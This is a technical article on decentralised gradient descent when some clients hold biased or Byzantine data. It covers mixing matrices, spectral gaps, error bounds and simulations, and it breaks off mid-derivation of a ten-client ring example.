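# Decentralised Gradient Descent with Biased Clients: How It Fails and How Robustness Is Analysed

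## Decentralised gradient descent and biased clients

Decentralised gradient descent trains one shared model across several organisations or devices when each holds its own data and no central server coordinates them. Each participant, or *client*, keeps its own copy of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A client repeatedly averages its copy with those of the clients it can communicate with, then adjusts the result slightly to fit its own data better. Clients send each other their parameters but not their data.

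The averaging lets a client benefit from data it never sees, but it also spreads errors. A client whose records are wrong pulls its own parameters towards a wrong answer. Its neighbours average those parameters into theirs, and their neighbours do the same a round later. After enough rounds, every client in the network has some of the error in its parameters.

A single hospital, for example, often sees too few patients with a given disease to train a reliable classifier, and privacy law limits what it may send elsewhere. Warnat-Herresthal, Schultze and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Learning for decentralized and confidential clinical machine learning*, trained disease classifiers on more than 16,400 blood transcriptomes (measurements of gene activity) and 95,000 chest X-rays without any site sharing its raw data. These classifiers outperformed those that individual sites could train alone.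 Swarm learning still uses a temporary coordinator. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* (Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes how a randomly chosen client collects everyone's parameters at each synchronisation, merges them and sends the result back. Decentralised gradient descent has no coordinator, and each hospital communicates only with its neighbours in the network. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Learn Electronic Health Records by Fully Decentralized Federated Learning*, trained models this way on large databases of real health records.

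In *Network Gradient Descent Algorithm for Decentralized Federated Learning*, Wu, Huang and Wang (2022) give three practical reasons for avoiding a server: an attacker who captures the server can reach every client, training stops if the server stops, and the server needs enough bandwidth to communicate with all clients at once.

### The update in two steps

Suppose there are $M$ clients with $n$ observations each, so $N = Mn$ in total. Client $m$ measures how badly a parameter $\theta$ fits its data by a local loss $L_m(\theta)$, the average over its $n$ observations of some loss $\ell$ such as the squared prediction error. The gradient $\nabla L_m(\theta)$ points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest, so a small step the other way improves the fit. In round $t$ client $m$ first averages parameters and then takes such a step:

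$$\tilde\theta_m^{\,t} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} w_{mk}\,\theta_k^{\,t}, \qquad\qquad \theta_m^{\,t+1} = \tilde\theta_m^{\,t} - \alpha\,\nabla L_m(\tilde\theta_m^{\,t}).$$

Client $m$ gives weight $w_{mk}$ to client $k$'s parameter, and this weight is zero when the two clients have no link. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the gradient step.

This method varies slightly between papers. In some, each client computes the gradient at its own old parameter $\theta_m^{\,t}$ instead of at the average, so that it can work on the gradient while it waits for messages. Most papers on malicious clients reverse the order, so that each client takes its gradient step first, then sends out the result and averages what it receives. With a constant learning rate, the two orders differ only in the point of the cycle at which the parameter is recorded, since averaging and gradient steps alternate either way.

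Research on decentralised optimisation goes back to the 1980s. Yuan, Ling and Yin (2013), in *On the Convergence of Decentralized Gradient Descent*, analysed the method with a fixed learning rate $\alpha$ and convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and showed that the error shrinks to a level proportional to $\alpha$. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, argued for using it in large-scale machine learning. Their version computes each gradient on a random sample of the data, and on slow networks it ran up to ten times faster than server-based training.

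### The mixing matrix and the spectral gap

The weights $w_{mk}$ form the *mixing matrix* $W$, with one row per client. Each row sums to one because each client takes a weighted average. The columns need not sum to one, and their sums determine how much influence each client has.

Take three hospitals A, B and C in a line, where B has links to both others and A and C have none to each other. Here are two ways of choosing weights on that same network:

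$$W_{\text{equal}}=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&1/2&0\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3\\ 0&1/2&1/2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{balanced}}=\begin{pmatrix}2/3&1/3&0\\ 1/3&1/3&1/3\\ 0&1/3&2/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Under the equal weights, each hospital gives itself and each of its neighbours the same weight. The columns then sum to 5/6, 4/3 and 5/6, so B has more influence than the other two. Under the balanced weights, every link has weight 1/3 and each hospital keeps the remaining weight for itself. Every column then sums to one, as every row does, which makes the matrix *doubly stochastic*.

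If the hospitals take no gradient steps and start from the parameters 3, 9 and 3, whose average is 5, one round with the balanced weights gives 5, 5 and 5. One round with the equal weights gives 6, 5 and 6, and further rounds settle at 39/7, about 5.57, because the network's long-run *influence weights* are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7, with B's the largest. Among matrices whose rows sum to one, only doubly stochastic ones always preserve the plain average. The others shift it towards the clients with more influence, and SE(W), the root-mean-square deviation of the column sums from one, measures the imbalance.

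Hospitals can only agree if the network is *connected*, meaning that a chain of links joins any two of them. The *spectral gap* $\gamma$ says how fast they agree. For a symmetric, doubly stochastic matrix, He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, state it through the inequality

$$\|Wx-\bar x\| \le (1-\gamma)\,\|x-\bar x\|,$$

where $x$ lists the clients' parameters and $\bar x$ is the same list with every entry replaced by the average. The gap is the largest $\gamma$ for which this holds whatever the starting point. Start the three hospitals at 3, 6 and 9. The balanced weights take them to 4, 6 and 8, then to about 4.67, 6 and 7.33. Disagreement falls to two thirds of its former size in every round, and no starting point does worse, so $\gamma = 1/3$. If A and C had a link too and every weight were 1/3, one round would bring all three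 to 6, and $\gamma$ would be 1. Cut the link between A and B instead, and A stays at 3 for ever while B and C meet at 7.5. That network has a gap of zero.

"Spectral" refers to the eigenvalues of $W$, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions. The second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value is $1-\gamma$, which is 2/3 in the example because $W$ multiplies the direction $(-3, 0, 3)$ by 2/3. Yuan, Ling and Yin write $1-\gamma$ as $\beta$, and their error bound stops falling at a level of order $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. At the same learning rate, that level is therefore about three times as high for the line of three hospitals as for the fully linked trio. Other papers use $\beta^2$ or a related quantity, so gaps from different papers are not directly comparable.

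### What makes a client abnormal

Let $\theta_0$ be the true parameter, the one that the sound clients have in common. A client is *abnormal* if its own data would lead it somewhere else even if it had an unlimited amount of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Decentralized Federated Learning for Robust Optimization*, write $\varrho$ for the fraction of such clients and describe the damage through the expected gradient at the truth,

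$$b_m = \mathbb{E}_m\big[\nabla \ell(X,Y;\theta_0)\big],$$

where $(X,Y)$ is one observation at client $m$, made up of features and a response. This *gradient bias* is zero for a normal client, since $\theta_0$ already minimises its expected loss. For an abnormal one it is not.

A simple case shows what the bias does. Three hospitals want the average level of some blood marker and use the loss $\tfrac12(Y-\theta)^2$, whose gradient is $\theta - Y$. Hospital C's instrument reads 2 units too high, so its gradient bias is $-2$. Even if all three hospitals start exactly at $\theta_0$, C's next step moves its parameter up by about $2\alpha$, and B averages part of that in. With the balanced weights and no sampling noise, the average of the three parameters follows

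$$\bar\theta^{\,t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\bar\theta^{\,t} + \alpha\big(\theta_0 + \tfrac23\big),$$

which settles at $\theta_0 + 2/3$. The learning rate has dropped out of the answer, and the matrix was already perfectly balanced.

Real corruption takes several forms, which differ in strength. The simulations in that 2025 paper use a linear regression with 50 features, ten of which have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest 0. In one variant, the abnormal clients' responses have the wrong sign. With independent standard normal features and half the squared error as the loss, the bias is $2\theta_0$, a vector of length about 6.3. In another, the abnormal clients' data follow a different relationship with only five non-zero coefficients, and the bias has length about 2.2. A third variant multiplies each feature by 0.7 and adds a random number between 0 and 1 but leaves the responses unchanged, so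 the features and responses no longer match. For images of handwritten digits, the usual corruption is label flipping, for example labelling every 3 as a 4 and every 9 as a 0.

Many differences between clients are harmless. A hospital with older patients has a different distribution of features, but if age affects the outcome there as it does elsewhere, the true parameter for its data is still $\theta_0$. In a correctly specified regression, the gradient at $\theta_0$ is, up to sign, the noise times the features, which averages to zero whatever the mix of patients. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore let the distribution of $X$ vary freely between normal clients and require only that the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ be the same.

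Much of the optimisation literature only bounds how far any normal client's gradient may lie from the normal clients' average gradient, without assuming a common $\theta_0$. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, call this bound $\xi$ and use a separate bound, $A$, for the poisoned clients. In their opening experiment, each of ten clients holds images of a single digit, and one client has flipped labels. A client that holds only sevens produces a gradient far from the average even though nothing is wrong with its data. For softmax regression (a linear classifier that outputs class probabilities) on such uneven data, $A$ and $\xi$ are of the same order, so the size of a client's deviation is a poor guide to whether it is poisoned.

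The abnormal clients so far follow the algorithm exactly, but on bad data, a setting called *data contamination*. A *Byzantine* client may send anything. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi allow Byzantine clients to know the data and models of all the others, collude, and send different messages to different neighbours, but not to alter a normal client's memory or tamper with messages between two normal clients. Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, point out that one Byzantine neighbour can set a plain average to zero or make it arbitrarily large. This literature therefore replaces the average with a *robust aggregator*, a rule that limits the effect of outlying messages.

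The difference also affects what the network can learn. Suppose B, the middle hospital, is the abnormal one. If B is Byzantine, A and C have no reliable way to exchange information, so they cannot train on their combined data. If B only has bad records, it still passes on what it receives, and A and C can learn from each other through it. A guarantee against Byzantine clients also covers data contamination, because a Byzantine client could send the same messages as a contaminated one. The reverse does not hold, because a defence against contamination may rely on every client following its instructions, which a Byzantine client need not do.

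### Two yardsticks

Statisticians measure success by the distance between a client's final parameter and $\theta_0$. An estimate has *root-N accuracy* if this distance is of order $1/\sqrt N$, which is the order of the sampling error when all $N$ observations are sound and the method makes full use of them. With 100 clients of 100 observations each, as in the simulations just described, $1/\sqrt N$ is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for a client working alone. This tenfold gain is the reason for joining the network.

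Two estimators serve as reference points. The *pooled estimator* minimises the loss over all clients' data, including the abnormal clients', and plain decentralised gradient descent approaches it when the learning rate is small and the network is well balanced. The *oracle estimator* uses only the normal clients' data, which requires knowing which clients are normal. In the blood marker example, suppose there are now 100 hospitals with 100 patients each, and one hospital has a faulty instrument. The oracle estimator excludes that hospital's data, which raises its sampling error negligibly, from 0.01 to about 0.01005. The pooled estimator includes the data and is off by 2/100, or 0.02, which is twice the sampling error.

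Deep networks rarely have a single best parameter to measure a distance from, so work on optimisation uses a different quantity. Let $f$ be the average of the normal clients' losses and $\bar\theta^{\,t}$ the average of their parameters after $t$ rounds. The yardstick is

$$\frac1K\sum_{t=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla f(\bar\theta^{\,t})\big\|^2,$$

the squared length of the normal clients' average gradient, itself averaged over $K$ rounds. A value near zero means that training has mostly stayed close to points where no small change improves the average fit. Since this says nothing about whether individual clients agree, papers usually bound the *consensus error*, the spread of the clients' parameters around their mean, separately.

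When every client is normal, Lian, Zhang and colleagues show that the average squared gradient tends to zero, at a rate of $1/\sqrt{MK}$ once $K$ is large. With abnormal clients, the bounds typically level off at a floor. In He, Karimireddy and Jaggi's bound, the floor is of order $\delta_{\max}\zeta^2/\gamma^2$, where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest total weight that any normal client gives to Byzantine neighbours, $\zeta^2$ bounds how much the normal clients' gradients differ, and $\gamma$ is the spectral gap of the network without the Byzantine clients. This is still a guarantee, because an unprotected average has no bound under the same attack. But the floor does not shrink as the clients collect more data, so on its own the bound cannot establish root-N accuracy.

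## Learning rate and network balance when every client's data are sound

When every client's data are sound, decentralised gradient descent can reach root-N accuracy if the learning rate is small and the network is close to balanced. Wu, Huang and Wang proved this without requiring a doubly stochastic mixing matrix, which most earlier analyses had assumed. Their result describes the algorithm's error on sound data, which is a baseline for measuring the damage from biased data.

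### Why the parameters converge

Take a linear regression $Y = X^\top\theta_0 + \varepsilon$ with $p$ features and half the squared error as the loss. Client $m$'s data then enter its update only through two averages over its $n$ observations, the matrix $S_m = \frac1n\sum XX^\top$ and the vector $s_m = \frac1n\sum XY$. The local gradient at $\theta$ is $S_m\theta - s_m$, so the two steps of a round combine into

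$$\theta_m^{\,t+1} = (I-\alpha S_m)\sum_{k=1}^{M} w_{mk}\,\theta_k^{\,t} + \alpha s_m .$$

The new parameters are a linear function of the old ones. If $\theta^{\,t}$ stacks all the clients' parameters into one long vector, a round becomes

$$\theta^{\,t+1} = \Delta\,(W\otimes I)\,\theta^{\,t} + \alpha s,$$

where $W\otimes I$ averages the neighbours' parameters coordinate by coordinate, $\Delta$ is the block-diagonal matrix with blocks $I-\alpha S_m$, and $s$ stacks the vectors $s_m$. A *stable solution* $\theta^*$ is a set of parameters that a further round leaves unchanged. Subtracting its equation removes the constant term:

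$$\theta^{\,t+1}-\theta^* = \Delta\,(W\otimes I)\,(\theta^{\,t}-\theta^*).$$

Suppose that no client is further than $E$ from its stable value. The averaging step gives each client a weighted mean of these errors, with non-negative weights that sum to one, so the result is no longer than $E$. The gradient step then multiplies client $m$'s error by $I-\alpha S_m$. Along an eigenvector of $S_m$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the factor is $1-\alpha\lambda$, which lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$ when $0<\alpha\lambda<2$. If every $S_m$ has only positive eigenvalues and

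$$0<\alpha<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(S_m)}\quad\text{for every client } m,$$

each round therefore multiplies $E$ by a factor below one, and the parameters converge from any starting point. The argument uses nothing about the network except that each row of $W$ consists of non-negative weights that sum to one. It holds even if no client communicates with any other, in which case each converges to its own local estimate. Convergence alone is thus no guarantee of accuracy.

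Wu, Huang and Wang assume $n>p$ because a client with fewer observations than parameters has a loss that is flat in some directions, and its gradient step leaves errors in those directions unchanged. They found a case with $n<p$ in which the algorithm need not converge. On star and simple circle networks, however, the algorithm still converges if the learning rate is small enough and the pooled data determine the parameter, because the other clients' gradient steps correct the errors that one client's step leaves.

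Tu and Sayed (2012), in *Diffusion Strategies Outperform Consensus Strategies for Distributed Estimation over Adaptive Networks*, had already proved the same independence from the network for clients that receive a new observation in every round. They also showed that this independence depends on where each client computes its gradient. In one of their examples, two clients estimate a single number, and the learning rate times the variance of the feature is 0.4 for one client and 0.6 for the other. Working alone, they would reduce their expected errors to 60% and 40% of the previous value in each step. Suppose instead that each client averages the two parameters, giving weight 0.85 to the other's and 0.15 to its own. If they compute their gradients at this weighted average, the expected error falls by about half in every round. If they compute them at their own old parameters, as some versions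 of the algorithm do, the error eventually grows by about 21% a round.

That version requires the learning rate to stay below a limit that depends on the network. *Distributed Consensus, Optimization, and Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) gives such a limit, which shrinks to zero as the smallest eigenvalue of $W$ approaches $-1$. In the two-client example, this eigenvalue is $-0.7$, and the limit is less than a third of the clients' learning rate.

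Averaging can also stabilise a client whose learning rate is too high for its own data. Tu and Sayed raised the 0.6 to 2.4, a value at which that client would diverge on its own. The pair still converges if the unstable client gives weight 0.8 to the stable one and the stable client gives weight 0.2 to the unstable one. Keeping each client's learning rate below $2/\lambda_{\max}(S_m)$ is therefore sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

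### Where the parameters settle

The stable solution has a simple form when the clients estimate a mean, as in the blood marker example. Every $S_m$ is then 1, and $s_m$ is the client's own average $y_m$. Solving for the stable solution gives

$$\theta^* = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,W^k y .$$

Each client ends up with a weighted average of all the local averages. The term $W^k y$ is the result of $k$ rounds of averaging, and the factor $(1-\alpha)^k$ discounts it, so data from nearby clients count for more. The pooled estimator gives every client the weight $1/M$ instead.

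A smaller learning rate weakens the discount. Suppose the three hospitals in a line use the balanced weights and have local averages 3, 6 and 9, so that the pooled estimate is 6. They settle at 5.25, 6 and 6.75 when $\alpha = 0.1$, and at about 5.91, 6 and 6.09 when $\alpha = 0.01$.

An unbalanced network causes an error that no learning rate removes. When $\alpha$ is small, high powers of $W$ dominate the sum. *Achieving Linear Speedup and Near-Optimal Complexity for Decentralized Optimization over Row-stochastic Networks* (2025) recalls that, under mild conditions on $W$, these powers approach a matrix whose rows all equal the influence weights. With the equal weights and local averages of 3, 9 and 3, a smaller learning rate brings the hospitals closer together, but they approach $39/7$, as they do when they only average, instead of the pooled estimate of 5.

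Neither error would arise if the hospitals had identical local averages, because any weighted average of equal numbers is that same number. The distance from the pooled estimator therefore depends on both how unequal the weights are and how much the clients' data differ.

### The bound

For linear regression with several features, Wu, Huang and Wang prove that, with probability tending to one,

$$\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\theta_m^*-\hat\theta\|^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; c\,\{\mathrm{SE}(W)+\alpha\}\,\{\mathrm{SE}(S)+\mathrm{SE}(s)\},$$

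where $\hat\theta$ is the pooled estimator and $c$ a constant. The left side is the root-mean-square distance of the clients from $\hat\theta$. On the right, $\mathrm{SE}(S)$ and $\mathrm{SE}(s)$ are the root-mean-square deviations of the matrices $S_m$ and vectors $s_m$ from their averages over the clients. Both are of order $1/\sqrt n$ if chance alone decides which client holds which observation, and they stay large if the clients' data differ systematically.

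The bound holds only if $W$ connects every client to every other, directly or through other clients, and $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ are below a threshold. This threshold is lower for networks that mix more slowly, so the condition depends on connectivity as well as balance.

Versini, Mangold and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Tight Analysis of Decentralized SGD*, calculated how connectivity affects the error for symmetric, doubly stochastic matrices, for which $\mathrm{SE}(W)=0$. To first order, the remaining error is proportional to $\alpha$, to the size of the local gradients at the common optimum, and to a network factor. Up to a constant, this factor is the largest value of $|\lambda/(1-\lambda)|$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W$ other than one. This maximum is 2 for the balanced line of three hospitals and 0 for the fully linked trio with equal weights. In the paper, each iteration ends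 with averaging, which leaves the fully linked trio with no error. Here, the hospitals step on their own data after averaging, so the trio keeps a disagreement of order $\alpha$.

### Balance in three networks

Write $c_k$ for the sum of column $k$ of $W$, the total weight that the clients give to client $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2(W)=\frac1M\,\|W^\top\mathbf 1-\mathbf 1\|^2=\frac1M\sum_{k=1}^{M}(c_k-1)^2 .$$

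Wu, Huang and Wang evaluate it for networks in which each client gives equal weight to the clients it listens to and none to itself.

In a *star*, a hub listens to all $M-1$ other clients, and they listen only to the hub. The hub's column sums to $M-1$ and every other column to $1/(M-1)$. The deviations from one are $M-2$ for the hub and $-(M-2)/(M-1)$ for each of the others, so

$$\mathrm{SE}^2(W)=\frac1M\left[(M-2)^2+\frac{(M-2)^2}{M-1}\right]=\frac{(M-2)^2}{M-1}.$$

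In a *directed circle*, each client listens to the next $D$ clients in a fixed order. Every client then has $D$ listeners, each of which gives it weight $1/D$, so all columns of $W$ sum to one and $\mathrm{SE}(W)=0$.

With *random neighbours*, each client picks $D$ others at random at the start and keeps them. Each of the $M-1$ other clients picks client $k$ with probability $D/(M-1)$, so the number of its listeners follows a binomial distribution with mean $D$ and variance $D\{1-D/(M-1)\}$. The column sum is this number divided by $D$, and its variance is the average value of $\mathrm{SE}^2(W)$:

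$$\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{SE}^2(W)\big]=\frac1D-\frac1{M-1}.$$

| Network | $\mathrm{SE}^2(W)$ | $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ for $M=10$ | $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ for $M=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | $(M-2)^2/(M-1)$ | 2.67 | 9.85 |
| Directed circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random neighbours, $D=2$ | $1/2-1/(M-1)$ on average | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Random neighbours, $D=6$ | $1/6-1/(M-1)$ on average | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The entries for random neighbours are square roots of the average $\mathrm{SE}^2(W)$. As the network grows, the star gets much worse, the circle stays the same and the random networks get slightly worse.

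From the star's large $\mathrm{SE}(W)$, Wu, Huang and Wang conclude that its estimator should be inconsistent for $M>2$, meaning that it would not approach $\theta_0$ as the data grow, but an upper bound cannot establish this. The star's influence weights are $1/2$ for the hub and $1/\{2(M-1)\}$ for each other client. If the clients estimate a mean from similar data and $\alpha$ is very small, the estimate is as accurate as one from the pooled data of $4(M-1)/M$ clients, which is 3.6 clients when $M=10$ and 3.96 when $M=100$. The estimate therefore improves as each client collects more observations, but adding clients barely helps. The hub's half share of the influence does more harm if the hub is the client with biased data.

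Because $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ reflects only a single round of averaging, *Near-Optimal Decentralized Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization with Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) instead uses equilibrium skewness, which compares the long-run influence weights with equal weights.

As with the line of three hospitals, other weights can balance the star. If each link has weight $1/M$ and every client puts its remaining weight on its own parameters, the matrix becomes doubly stochastic and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ drops to zero. But the spectral gap is then only $1/M$, so the parameters mix slowly and the learning rate has to be smaller.

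### What root-N accuracy requires

The pooled estimator is within order $1/\sqrt N$ of $\theta_0$. The clients match its accuracy if their distance from it is $o(1/\sqrt N)$, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt N$.

When clients have similar data, $\mathrm{SE}(S)+\mathrm{SE}(s)$ is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Since $1/\sqrt N = 1/\sqrt n \cdot 1/\sqrt M$, it is enough for $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ to be $o(1/\sqrt M)$. When the data differ systematically, the difference between clients does not shrink with $n$, so $\alpha$ and $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ must both be $o(1/\sqrt N)$. With 100 clients of 100 observations each, both must be well below 0.1 for similar data and well below 0.01 for dissimilar data. Wu, Wang and colleagues use the stricter condition when some clients are abnormal.

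The directed circle meets the balance condition exactly. A network with randomly chosen neighbours meets it only if each client receives from most of the others. With $M=100$ clients, $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ is still about 0.1 when each has $D=50$ neighbours. In simulations, however, estimates came close to the pooled estimator with far fewer neighbours.

### Other loss functions

For a general loss, the matrix that multiplies the error changes from round to round, because the curvature of the loss depends on where the parameters are. Wu, Huang and Wang therefore follow the distance from the pooled estimator directly. In each round, client $m$ adds $-\alpha\nabla L_m(\hat\theta)$ to its error. These local gradients sum to zero over all clients, since $\hat\theta$ minimises the total loss, but individually they pull the clients apart. The resulting bound is

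$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\theta_m^{\,t}-\hat\theta\|^2\Big)^{1/2}\le c\,\{\mathrm{SE}(W)+\alpha\}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|\nabla L_m(\theta_0)\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The bound requires the curvature of every local loss to lie between two positive constants. If this holds only near $\hat\theta$, it still applies as long as the clients start close enough to $\hat\theta$.

Measuring the difference between clients by their gradients, rather than by comparing $S_m$ and $s_m$, allows a looser condition. Normal clients with different mixes of patients may have very different $S_m$, but their gradients at $\theta_0$ are only of order $1/\sqrt n$, so $o(1/\sqrt M)$ is enough.

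The bound also covers data that are not randomly distributed across clients. Suppose a sound sample is sorted by response and each client gets one slice. A client using only its slice would estimate the wrong parameter, so its gradient bias is not zero. Across the network, however, the biases cancel, the pooled estimator stays correct, and the clients can reach it under the $o(1/\sqrt N)$ condition. Biases from corrupted records at a few clients do not cancel this way.

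### Simulations

Wu, Huang and Wang tested the theory with $N = 10{,}000$ observations spread over $M = 200$ clients, 50 each. They assigned observations to clients either at random or after sorting them by response. They repeated every setting 500 times, started all parameters at zero and recorded the clients' mean squared distance from $\theta_0$.

The linear regression experiment used eight features, true coefficients $(3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0)$ and learning rates of 0.005, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The circle ($D=1$) had the lowest median error, random neighbours ($D=2$) had a somewhat higher one, and the star had the highest. On each network, a smaller learning rate led to slower convergence but a more accurate final estimate. The same pattern held for logistic regression, with rates from 0.02 to 0.2, and for Poisson regression, a model for counts, with rates from 0.0002 to 0.0008.

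A perfectly balanced network such as the circle can still need a very small learning rate. With $D=1$, each client replaces its own parameter with its neighbour's without averaging, so information reaches distant clients only after many rounds. For estimating a mean on a circle of 200 clients, the formula gives a mean squared error 5.1 times that of the pooled estimator at $\alpha=0.05$ and 1.08 times at $\alpha=0.005$. All four learning rates in the linear simulation are above the theorem's threshold for this circle, which is below 0.001, so the theorem does not guarantee the good results there.

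Sorting the data made little difference in any of the three models. Wu, Huang and Wang suggest that small learning rates and a large number of clients hid the effect. The design of the linear regression probably also contributed, because its features explain about 95% of the variance of the response. Sorting by response therefore mostly sorts the clients by their features, which does little harm, so this simulation is a mild test of dissimilar data.

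A further experiment varied the number of random neighbours, $D$, with learning rates of 0.002, 0.02 and 0.0002 for the linear, logistic and Poisson models. The median error fell sharply as $D$ rose from 1 to 2, and from $D=6$ onwards the clients did about as well as the pooled estimator. Yet for $M=200$ clients and $D=6$, $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ is about 0.40, well above $1/\sqrt M\approx 0.07$.

The bound is pessimistic here because it covers the worst case, in which the most influential clients also have the most unusual data. If both are random, much of the error cancels. A rough calculation for clients whose data are alike gives the size of the remaining error. Let $r$ be a client's influence weight times $M$, so that $r$ averages one. A client's $r$ is the sum of $r/D$ over its listeners, and in a large random network the average of $r^2$, called $q$, approximately satisfies $q = 1+q/D$, which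 gives $q \approx D/(D-1)$. With a very small learning rate, the mean squared error is $q$ times that of the pooled estimator. This factor is 2 for $D=2$ and 1.2 for $D=6$, in line with the simulations. The formula has no finite value for $D=1$, where following the links from any client ends in a loop and only the clients on that loop have any long-run influence.

### Image classifiers

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so neither theorem covers them. Wu, Huang and Wang trained two, after sorting the images by label so that most clients had only one class. They trained LeNet, a small network with 61,706 parameters, on MNIST's 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, divided among 40 clients. They trained MobileNet, which has about 3.5 million parameters and was pretrained on the larger ImageNet dataset, on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs, divided among 25 clients.

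Each dataset was tested on three networks: a star, a circle with $D=2$, and random neighbours with $D=6$. $\mathrm{SE}(W)$ is about 6.1 for the star and 0.38 for the random network with 40 clients, and about 4.7 and 0.35 with 25 clients. The star had the highest average prediction error on held-out images and the widest spread of errors between clients. The circle did slightly better than the random network, and by the end of training both could match a single computer that held all the data.

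The influence weights could plausibly explain the star network's result. If they carry over from convex losses, the hub has half of the long-run influence, and it has probably seen only one class of image.

On CIFAR-10 the clients computed each gradient from a batch of 128 images, which adds random noise that the theorems leave out. For strongly convex losses and symmetric, doubly stochastic matrices, Versini and colleagues show that averaging reduces the effect of such noise. To first order in $\alpha$, the variance of each client's parameter is inversely proportional to the number of clients, whatever the network.

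### What a small learning rate costs

Wu, Huang and Wang also give a bound after a finite number of rounds $t$. It adds to the permanent error a term that shrinks with time,

$$\delta_0\,(1-\alpha\kappa)^t,$$

where $\delta_0$ is the largest initial distance of any client from the pooled estimator and $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature of the local losses. The number of rounds needed to make this term negligible is roughly proportional to $1/\alpha$.

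In the linear simulation, the clients start about 3.9 away from $\theta_0$. If $\kappa$ were 1, reducing that distance to 0.01 would take about 120 rounds at $\alpha=0.05$ and about 1,200 at $\alpha=0.005$. The flattest direction of this regression has a curvature below 0.4, so the true numbers are at least 2.5 times as large. Clients exchange parameters with their neighbours every round, so a tenfold smaller learning rate also means about ten times the communication.

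Versini and colleagues relate the number of rounds to the target error $\epsilon$. When the learning rate has to shrink to reach that error, the number of rounds grows like $1/\epsilon$ times a logarithm, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the rounds needed. Poor network connectivity and differences between clients increase the number further.

A common compromise is to start with a larger learning rate and reduce it later. Wu, Huang and Wang did this for the image classifiers. For the digits, they started at 0.01 and reduced the rate to 0.005 after 1,000 rounds and to 0.001 after 4,000. They leave open how best to choose such a schedule.

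Versini and colleagues propose Richardson–Romberg extrapolation, which combines the results of runs at different learning rates. Because the error is nearly linear in $\alpha$, a suitable combination cancels most of it. In the balanced line of hospitals with local averages 3, 6 and 9, hospital A settles at 5.25 with $\alpha=0.1$ and at about 5.59 with $\alpha=0.05$. Doubling the second result and subtracting the first gives about 5.93, much closer to the pooled estimate of 6. The method saves communication and requires no knowledge of the network's structure. It cannot correct for imbalance, because that part of the error does not shrink with the learning rate.

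## One biased client in a network of ten

A small learning rate and a balanced network bring every client close to the pooled estimate. If one client's data are biased, the pooled estimate is wrong, so every client ends up close to the wrong answer. A network of ten clients is small enough to compute the error exactly by hand. The calculation below follows directly from the update rule and is not taken from a published paper.

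### The resting point

Give client $m$ the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-c_m)^2$, so that on its own it would settle at $c_m$. Nine normal clients have $c_m=0$, which is the true parameter, and the biased client has $c_m=b$. Its gradient at the truth is $-b$, so $b$ is the size of its gradient bias. Leave out sampling noise for now. A round of averaging followed by a gradient step is then

$$\theta_m^{\,t+1} = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=1}^{10} w_{mk}\,\theta_k^{\,t} + \alpha\,c_m .$$

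Each client keeps a share $1-\alpha$ of its neighbourhood average and fills the remaining share $\alpha$ with its own local answer. In vector form this is $\theta^{\,t+1}=(1-\alpha)W\theta^{\,t}+\alpha c$. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly leads to the same stable solution as for any clients that estimate a mean, with $c$ in place of the local averages:

$$\theta^* = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,W^k c .$$

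After $k$ rounds of averaging, client $j$'s starting value has weight $(W^k)_{mj}$ in client $m$'s value. The error at a normal client $m$ is therefore $b$ times a discounted sum of these weights over $k$, where $j$ is the biased client.

The influence weights give the overall size of the error. Let $\pi$ be the vector of influence weights, which sum to one and satisfy $\pi^\top W=\pi^\top$. Further multiplications by $W$ leave $\pi^\top$ unchanged, so $\pi^\top W^k=\pi^\top$ for every $k$, and

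$$\pi^\top\theta^* = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\,\pi^\top c = \pi^\top c ,$$

because the factors $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ add up to one. The influence-weighted average of the ten estimates equals the influence-weighted average of the ten local answers for every $\alpha$. If the biased client is client $j$, this average is $\pi_j b$. The learning rate affects only how the error is spread over the clients.

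Wu, Chen and Ling give the matching derivation for clients that take the gradient step first and average afterwards. The influence-weighted average of the clients' parameters again settles at the influence-weighted average of their local answers. They use this result to argue that even a perfect robust aggregator, which gives each normal client an exact weighted average of its normal neighbours, leaves an error if the weights are not doubly stochastic. The clients then minimise a weighted average of their losses rather than the unweighted average.

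### A directed ring

Arrange the ten clients in a directed ring, in which each client listens only to the next one and gives its own old parameter no weight. The biased client's value reaches a client $d$ links away after $d$ rounds, and again after $d+10$, $d+20$ and so on. Adding up these contributions gives that client's error:

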